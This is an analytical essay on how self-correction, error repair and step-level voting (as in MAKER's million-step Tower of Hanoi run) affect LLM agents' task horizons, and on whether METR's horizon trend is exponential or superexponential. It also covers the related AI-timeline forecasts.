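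Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, measured both rates in newer models. Across 82 combinations of 29 open models and three tests, asking for one revision lowered accuracy in 39. Zhang gives full counts for six combinations, on reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and causal reasoning (Corr2Cause). The last column applies r/(q + r) to them:

| Model and test | Spoils right answers | Repairs wrong answers | Accuracy before and after one revision | Long-run level, calculated here |
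|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 1.4% | 20.7% | 86% → 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 5.4% | 35.0% | 89% → 88% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 19.1% | 35.0% | 17% → 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 4.2% | 48.1% | 80% → 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 3.3% | 40.1% | 67% → 78% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 3.4% | 26.5% | 64% → 71% | 89% |

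All six models repaired wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. In five of them, the repair rate was more than four times the spoiling rate, but none reached the ratio of 19 needed for a long-run accuracy of 95%. Llama 3.1 70B lost accuracy because it started above its long-run level, with so many more right answers than wrong ones that it spoiled more than it repaired.

According to Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, revision helps only if r/q, the rate at which it fixes wrong answers divided by the rate at which it spoils right ones, is greater than the current accuracy divided by one minus that accuracy. The ratio has to exceed 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so the better the first answers are, the harder they are to improve by revision. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right, then 183 after reviewing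 its answers. Reitich points out that it had only nine wrong answers to fix and must have spoiled between eight and 17 right ones.

Liu and Meng derive the same rule in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and apply it to seven models. Self-correction avoided lowering accuracy only in models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. Telling GPT-4o mini to verify an answer before changing it cut the share of right answers it made wrong from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The prompt hardly helped the model find more errors.

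Both rates can vary for the same model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100. A change in an agent's context could therefore move it across the threshold in either direction.

The rates also have to stay the same from one check to the next. If the rates Zhang measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed constant, a second revision would gain 57% as much as the first. *Reflection or Re-Generation* (2026), which let models revise up to five times on a different test, found almost no further gain after the first revision. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* also found that gains came early when GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired failing programs, with the first of ten attempts bringing 53% of the total improvement. Among the runs that never recovered,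 38 to 49% produced the same wrong program all ten times.

These results suggest that agents repair some errors quickly and others never, so an average recovery rate describes neither group. More checks don't help with the errors they never repair if each check repeats the same oversight. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues mathematically that if rounds of self-critique share a blind spot, further agreement between them adds little evidence that the answer is right.

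### Several errors at once

In the two-state model, one repair makes the whole work correct, however many mistakes it contains. An agent that has misread a fee rule, mixed up two variables and deleted a test has to make three repairs, and it may make new errors in the meantime.

Suppose new errors keep arriving at rate q while old ones are open. An agent that repairs them one at a time, at rate r, will have no open errors a fraction 1 − q/r of the time in the long run. If it can work on all of them in parallel, each with its own chance r of repair at every step, the fraction is e^(−q/r). Both are standard results from the theory of queues and are accurate when q and r are small. They raise the recovery rate that an unlimited horizon requires:

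| Required success | One repair fixes everything | Repairs in parallel | Repairs one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | r = q | r = 1.44q | r = 2q |
| 80% | r = 4q | r = 4.5q | r = 5q |
| 99% | r = 99q | r = 99.5q | r = 100q |

The number of open errors matters a good deal at 50% reliability and less at higher reliability, because a highly reliable agent rarely has two open errors at once. If an agent repairs errors one at a time, at 1.5 times the rate at which it makes them, its backlog does not keep growing. But its work contains at least one error two-thirds of the time, so it fails most long tasks. Fixing errors faster than making them is therefore not enough to make even the 50% horizon unlimited.

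Repairs can also cause new errors. If each repair introduces c new errors on average, one original error leads to an average of 1 + c + c² + … repairs. If c is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − c), or two repairs at c = 0.5 and ten at c = 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the average number of repairs is infinite. For an agent that repairs errors one at a time, the threshold at 50% success becomes r = 2q/(1 − c), so with c = 0.5 it has to repair errors four times as fast as it makes them.

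In Reitich's experiment, Llama 3.2's revisions broke 8% of the working programs, or 28% with the extra material. If real repairs broke things at the same rates, c would be well below 1. But those programs were short and needed no repair. In the backtesting job, changing how one kernel stores its totals could break every kernel that reads them.

An agent may also repair the effects of an error but not its source. Rahman and colleagues found that reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while wrong actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all. Most wrong actions therefore followed from an earlier mistake. An agent that corrects each bad action but keeps the mistaken plan behind them will continue to make more.

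### Errors that stay

In all the models so far, the agent can eventually repair any error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* drops this assumption by adding a third state, permanent failure. At each step, clean work becomes contaminated with probability q, and contaminated work becomes clean again with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. In the paper's example, where q = 3% and b = 5%, raising r from zero to 25% increases the chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

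The same probabilities give these horizons, calculated here:

| Recovery rate per step | Share of errors that become permanent | Half of runs have failed permanently after | Half of runs are no longer clean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44 steps | 23 steps |
| 25% | 17% | 153 steps | 132 steps |
| 50% | 9% | 268 steps | 248 steps |
| 95% | 5% | 476 steps | 456 steps |

The last column is closer to METR's measure, because METR counts work as a failure even if the agent could still have repaired it. With r at 50%, the agent repairs errors almost 17 times as fast as it makes them. The two-state model would then predict 94% success on tasks of any length, but in the three-state model, half the runs have failed permanently after about 270 steps. Even with r at 95%, the highest rate that b = 5% allows, one contamination in 20 immediately becomes permanent.

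The horizon stays finite because each error has a fixed chance of becoming permanent. Call the share of errors that the agent never repairs u. Permanent errors then occur at a rate of q × u per step, and the 50% horizon is approximately

H = 0.69/(q × u)

This is the formula for error compounding without repair, except that it counts only the errors that escape repair. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps if it repairs nothing, 690 if it repairs 90% of its errors and 6,900 if it repairs 99%. Halving the share of errors that escape repair lengthens the horizon as much as halving the error rate. The formula ignores errors that are still open when the task ends, so it is most accurate when the agent repairs errors quickly.

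A high average recovery rate can hide errors that the agent can't repair. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps. For nine-tenths of its errors, it has a 10% chance of repairing the error at each later step, and it can't repair the rest. The average recovery rate for new errors is 9%, nine times the error rate, so the two-state model would predict 90% success at any length. But the unrepairable errors accumulate, and the actual 50% horizon is about 600 steps.

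Errors can also go unrepaired because they get harder to repair with time, as the results of Hu and colleagues suggest. Suppose the chance of repairing an error starts at 5% per step, five times the 1% error rate, and halves every ten steps. An error that the agent doesn't catch early will probably remain. About 47% of errors are never repaired, and the 50% horizon is roughly 150 steps. If we compared q with r only at the moment an error occurs, we would predict no limit on task length.

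*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that u could rise as models improve, contrary to what one might expect. It hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as setting up a problem wrongly, which a second look is less likely to fix. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. DeepSeek corrected about 20% of its errors, with little gain after the first round, whereas GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% by the third.

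If this is right, lower error rates may lengthen horizons less than they appear to. For example, over 10,000 steps, an agent might make 100 errors and repair 90, while a newer model makes 20 and repairs ten. Both leave ten errors unrepaired, so both have a 50% horizon of about 690 steps. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek covers only a few older models and no long tasks, but it does show why q and u need to be measured separately.

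### Voting before each step

An agent can also keep errors out of its work by trying each step several times and comparing the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes a system named MAKER that did this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

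MAKER gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by m votes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

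1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

For a model that gets 99% of single steps right, this gives:

| Required lead m | Chance that the step goes wrong | 50% horizon | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 steps | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 670,000 steps | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million steps | 4.1 |

Each vote added to the lead multiplies the horizon by 99, so the lead needed for a task of n steps grows only with the logarithm of n. The total number of model calls grows as n × ln(n). A task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger. If the model were right only 90% of the time, the lead would have to be about three votes larger.

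GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was low enough that MAKER needed a lead of only three votes to choose a move, and it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Voting settled the great majority of moves in the first three rounds, though one took 18. Because MAKER votes before it makes a move, voting could also protect against irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

The method depends on very small steps. If each call had to produce a long sequence of moves, two correct answers would be rare because every move would have to be right. By the paper's cost formula, a model that gets 99% of single steps right would cost about 2.7 times as much to run in blocks of 100 steps as in single steps, and about 23,000 times as much in blocks of 1,000. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the run tested whether models could carry out a known plan. They describe finding the plan as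 a separate problem and report only preliminary work on it, in which agents split large multiplications into smaller parts themselves.

Voting also works only if the model doesn't make the same mistake each time. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers and generated new ones, which reduced shared errors.

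Suppose that on one step in 10,000 the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Requiring a larger lead to win the vote makes that wrong answer more certain to win. By the same formula as before, 0.69/(q × u), the 50% horizon can't exceed about 6,900 steps, however many votes the system takes. If the model errs on 1% of steps overall, these repeated errors are the 1% of its mistakes that voting doesn't correct.

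The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1956, when computer parts often failed. He showed that a machine could compute reliably with unreliable parts if each part failed rarely enough and the failures were independent. The machine would keep several copies of every signal and repeatedly restore them by majority vote. The parts that took the vote were also unreliable, unlike MAKER's vote counter.

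A simple version of the calculation shows why there is a threshold. Take three copies of a signal, each wrong with probability x, and a voting part that reverses the majority with probability e. The result is wrong with probability

e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

If e, the chance that a voting part makes an error, is below 1/6, repeated voting can keep the error rate below one half. With e = 1%, for example, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however many rounds of voting follow. Errors then no longer accumulate with length, but the final output is never more reliable than the last voting part. If e is above 1/6, the error rate drifts toward one half, where the signal carries no information.

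MAKER avoids von Neumann's threshold because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts. The software only has to check whether two moves are identical. In the backtesting job, two correct kernels could look quite different, so a model would have to judge whether they do the same thing. That model would make errors of its own, and they might be the same errors made in writing the kernels.

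### How fast escapes must become rarer

*Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* quotes *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as saying that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that this is impossible if there is any chance of an unrecoverable error. The objection is right if that chance stays above some fixed level at every step, but it can be wrong if the chance keeps falling. For example, suppose an agent's chance of an unrecoverable error is 1% at the first step, a quarter of 1% at the second, a ninth of 1% at the third, and so on. The agent could make such an error at any step, yet it would succeed more than 98% of the time on a task of any length.

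An agent might achieve something similar by checking more thoroughly when a task is longer. Let u be the share of errors that escape on a task of n steps. Success is about e^(−q × u × n), which stays at or above 50% only if u is no larger than 0.69/(q × n). For an agent that errs on 1% of steps, that means:

| Task length | Largest share of errors that may escape |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 6.9% |
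| 10,000 steps | 0.69% |
| 1 million steps | 0.0069% |

For repair to remove the limit on task length, u has to fall at least as fast as tasks grow. If u fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, from 10% on 100-step tasks to 1% on 10,000-step tasks, the horizon would still be about 4,800 steps.

Repair removes the limit on task length only if the share of errors that escape it is zero or keeps shrinking in proportion as tasks get longer. Repairing errors faster than they occur is not enough. MAKER shows that shrinking the share can take little extra computation when the model's errors are independent, because at 99% accuracy one more vote cuts it by a factor of 99. Repeated self-checks by the same model don't have this effect if it keeps missing the same errors, and a larger budget can't restore information that the agent has deleted.

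The premise also has to hold for every part of the task. Agents on the backtesting job could vote on each line of code and compare thousands of results with the old program's. But if they all misread which features the user wanted to keep, they would vote the same way and the tests would pass. The share of such errors that go undetected would be the same in a week-long job as in an eight-hour one.

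## Whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially

If agents caught a growing share of their errors as tasks got longer, their horizons could rise without limit. One place to look for signs of this is the record of past horizons, which METR plots on a logarithmic scale against release dates. Exponential growth appears on this plot as a straight line, while superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, bends upward.

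### The straight-line fit

METR takes the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon and fits a straight line against the model's release date:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

The doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, which matters more for forecasting. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, they calculated that halving the horizon would delay reaching a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

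Fits to more recent models give shorter doubling times, as METR found when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days, using the original estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the newer suite. At the three rates in the last column, the leading horizon a year later would be 19, 37 or 92 hours. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is closest to 37 hours but too rough to rule out the other two. Newsroom America also reports that METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially in its November 2026 update.

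The latest part of the trend is the least certain because there are so few long tasks. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months means a doubling every two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to also allow for almost no growth. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the leading horizon has reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast.

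### A curve or a single change of pace

Doubling times have shortened in recent years. Superexponential growth would cause this, but so would a single speed-up around 2024 followed by exponential growth. The fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days fits either explanation, because the three periods overlap and a single speed-up would also give a shorter doubling time for each later starting date.

Kwa and colleagues suggest a possible cause for such a change. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row. This training could keep speeding up growth or provide a one-time gain that ends once developers have made the easy improvements.

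Estimating the doubling time separately for each year avoids the overlap but leaves very few models in each estimate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got 143 days in one analysis and about three months in another, which left out the shortest tasks. When estimates for the same year range from about three months to six, a drop from one year to the next is weak evidence that horizons are growing faster than exponentially.

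The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the horizon of an AI whose ability grew at a constant rate would rise quickly through that range. Leading models crossed it between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, and the end of 2024. This may explain some of the faster growth after 2023, but not the growth since 2024.

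Errors in METR's times for long tasks could also distort the measured trend. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if its time estimates for long tasks were consistently too high or too low. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility that the public data can't test. If METR timed stronger people on harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and METR would underestimate the growth.

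### Several curves through the same points

Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic models of how horizons grow over time, and only the exponential fitted well. In the hyperbola's simplest form, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before some final date, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its poor fit is evidence against acceleration that extreme, but not against doubling times that shorten by 5 or 10% each time.

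Moss fitted gentler curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026). The analysis estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, then fits different curves to ability over time. Ability is like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve bends upward, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

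When Moss scored how well the four shapes predicted results that the fit had left out, the scores were too close to separate them. The forecasts were not:

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
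| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The fitted power law bent upward, so under that model the data gave no support to a slowdown. But a curve that levels off fitted about as well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

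Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would probably fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves with the older models included and still couldn't tell which fit best. Moss didn't fit a line with a single break around the release of o1, although Moss thought it visually matched METR's graph better than an unbroken line. Without that comparison, a small advantage for an upward curve might only reflect the break.

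Hilton went further than Moss and called it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superexponential growth, largely agreed about the measurements but replied that the group's main reasons for expecting this growth were conceptual.

### The infinite-horizon argument

The best-known conceptual reason appears in an appendix by Kwa and colleagues. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here a system that can do every task that human experts can. With its unstated premises filled in, the argument runs:

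1. A system's X% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to X%.
2. Given enough time, experts can complete tasks of any length.
3. An AGI completes every task that experts can complete, with a success rate of at least X%.
4. However long the task, the AGI's success rate therefore never falls below X%, so its X% horizon is infinite.
5. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon on every date. If an AGI arrives on some date, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially by then.

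The conclusion follows from the premises. It also requires less of an AGI than the word "infinite" suggests, since a system with an infinite 50% horizon could still fail half of its tasks.

But the argument rests on the assumption that an AGI will arrive and provides no independent reason to expect acceleration. Someone who thinks that horizons will double every four months forever can deny that such a system will ever exist. The argument also doesn't establish when the acceleration would start. Horizons could keep doubling every four months until the week developers found a way to remove the limit, so even knowing that an AGI will arrive would help little with forecasts of the next few years.

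The AI Futures Project argues that horizon growth could accelerate because people have "meta-skills", general abilities that let them handle projects of any length. These might include planning, taking stock and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so if an agent acquired the same abilities, each doubling of its horizon should be easier than the last. Hilton doubted that such skills let people do projects of any length, but did not extend this doubt to acceleration caused by AI speeding up AI research.

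### How much easier each doubling gets

The AI Futures Project built the idea into its forecasting model as a number, d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the coding horizon is than the one before. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, each doubling takes d times as long as the previous one. When the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

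T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the total time for n doublings never exceeds T/(1 − d) months, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If d is 1, growth is exponential and n doublings take nT months. If d is above 1, growth is slower than exponential.

For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling of four months, the formula gives:

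| d | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to 125 working years | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 290 hours | 1,700 hours | 68 months | Never |
| 1 | 320 hours | 2,600 hours | 50 months | Never |
| 0.92 | 390 hours | 9,200 hours | 32 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 510 hours | 740,000 hours | 23 months | 27 months |

After a year, the horizon with d = 0.92 is only 22% longer than with d = 1, whereas METR's error bars for a single model have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction. A forecaster may therefore be unable to tell the two values apart from a year of data, even though they lead to very different dates.

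In the original version of the AI Futures model, raising d from 0.92 to 1 under the default settings delayed the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Under faster settings based on an arrival in 2027, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes this sensitivity and proposes a model with eight parameters instead of 33. It notes that changing d alone could move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

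A change in T is easier to handle because it scales every time in the table by the same factor. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The current version of the model relies less on horizons. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project explained that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The model now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the work of software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up today, with the part above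 1 doubling every five months, and a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder. If that doubling time stayed constant, the speed-up would grow from twofold to 20-fold in about 21 months. The version based on horizons, which depends on d, is still an option.

One superexponential forecast has already proved too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the group published in 2025, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform* that August, a reader called it strong evidence against the curve. METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes for one of the best models of late 2025, just over a sixth of the forecast. This is evidence against that curve, but a superexponential curve with d closer to 1 or a slower start would have fitted better. The group itself estimates that AI progress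 has been roughly 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

### If some errors always remain

A participant in the discussion under Hilton's post also objected that unrecoverable errors keep every horizon finite. A system that is 99% reliable on million-year tasks, the participant argued, must be less reliable on ten-million-year tasks, even if each longer task is only ten of the shorter ones in a row. If the errors are independent, the system would succeed at ten in a row 90% of the time and at 69 in a row half the time, so its 50% horizon would be 69 million years.

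Even if AGI needs only a finite horizon, whether growth must be superexponential depends on how long that horizon is and how soon AGI arrives. Growing from 40 hours to 69 million working years takes about 32 doublings, or 11 years at 4.3 months each. Growth would have to speed up for such a system to arrive within five years, but not for it to arrive in 15. A horizon of 125 working years would take only about four and a half years of ordinary exponential growth, until 2031.

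People fail at long tasks too, which casts doubt on the premise about an AGI's success rate. An AI that exactly matched the people METR timed on every task would have their 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, which leading agents passed in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. They would have expected around eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, but the payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early. Still, even well-paid experts fail at some long projects, and an AI that only matched them would too.

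The AI Futures Project acknowledged the difficulty in an earlier forecast, noting that METR scores AIs on their absolute success rate, not on whether they do better than people. One of its forecasters later said that longer tasks are more likely to contain an ambiguity or a bug that makes them unsolvable, and guessed that an AGI would have an infinite horizon on a suite without such faults. The forecaster considered the million-year example the best reason for doubt.

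An alternative is to define the horizon relative to people, as the task length at which they begin to outperform the AI. This can be infinite even if the AI always makes some errors, as long as human success falls at least as fast. Suppose that both success curves are log-logistic, that people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly as in METR's data, and that the AI has a 50% horizon of five hours:

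| Slope of the AI's curve | Length at which people overtake the AI |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 185 hours |
| 0.7 | 6,900 hours, or about 3.4 working years |
| 0.65 | 9.4 million hours, or about 4,700 working years |
| 0.6 | Never |

The AI is equally good at five-hour tasks in every row, but tiny changes in slope take the relative horizon from a month to infinity. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares slopes in this way and concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with the human slope. The post also calls the trend in slopes quite noisy and favors extrapolating the horizon itself. The noise is a serious problem, since Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope for all AIs predicts results better than separate ones. If that shared slope were 0.8, the relative horizon would stay finite and grow exponentially, though it would double four times as often.

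### Two sources of acceleration

Horizons may grow faster than exponentially for only some kinds of work. Cotra points to very well-specified software tasks, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler or porting a large game. These tasks would take a person weeks or months, but agents with much shorter measured horizons have done some of them, imperfectly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes such results to feedback. An agent that can test its work keeps improving it, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. According to the post, progress on 50% horizons for this kind of work is already well into a superexponential phase.

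This fits the conditions under which repair removes the limit on task length, because a good test catches errors before they become permanent. Where nobody can write such a test, this mechanism gives no reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. In METR's November update, for example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite that mixes both kinds of work could show exponential or faster growth, depending on the mixture.

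Horizon growth could also accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times, and attributed most of the gain to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

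If the speed of research doubled once, the horizon's doubling time would halve, but growth would still be exponential. Growth would be superexponential if the gains compounded, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next by more than the last did. This would not require an infinite horizon or meta-skills. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

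### Evidence that would favor each side

Waiting for the curves to separate may not work, because by then the horizons may be too long to measure. In the example with a first doubling of four months, the horizons after two years would be about 9,200 hours for d = 0.92 and 2,600 hours for d = 1. Good measurements could detect that 3.6-fold difference, but an evaluator would need tasks that take a person between one and five years, and METR already struggles to time tasks that take a day.

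The shape of the success curve is easier to study. An infinite horizon requires an agent's success rate to stop falling beyond some task length. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, METR's curve with a slope of 1 predicts 33% success on 80-hour tasks and 20% on 160-hour tasks. If success stayed near 50% at all three lengths, and newer models leveled off at higher rates, that would favor the infinite-horizon view. If each new model's curve kept the same shape and only moved toward longer tasks, that would favor continued exponential growth. The tasks would have to be equally well specified at each length, because otherwise differences in how well they were specified could look like differences in the agents' performance.

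Researchers could also measure the share of errors that agents leave uncorrected on tasks of different lengths. If that share fell in proportion to task length, it would support the case for an unlimited horizon, while a constant share would support the objection about unrecoverable errors.

To find the cause of any acceleration, forecasters would need to compare horizons with effective compute as well as with dates. If each doubling took fewer months than the last but the same proportional increase in effective compute, the likely cause would be faster research. If each doubling took a smaller proportional increase than the last, longer tasks would be getting easier to reach, as a value of d below 1 implies.
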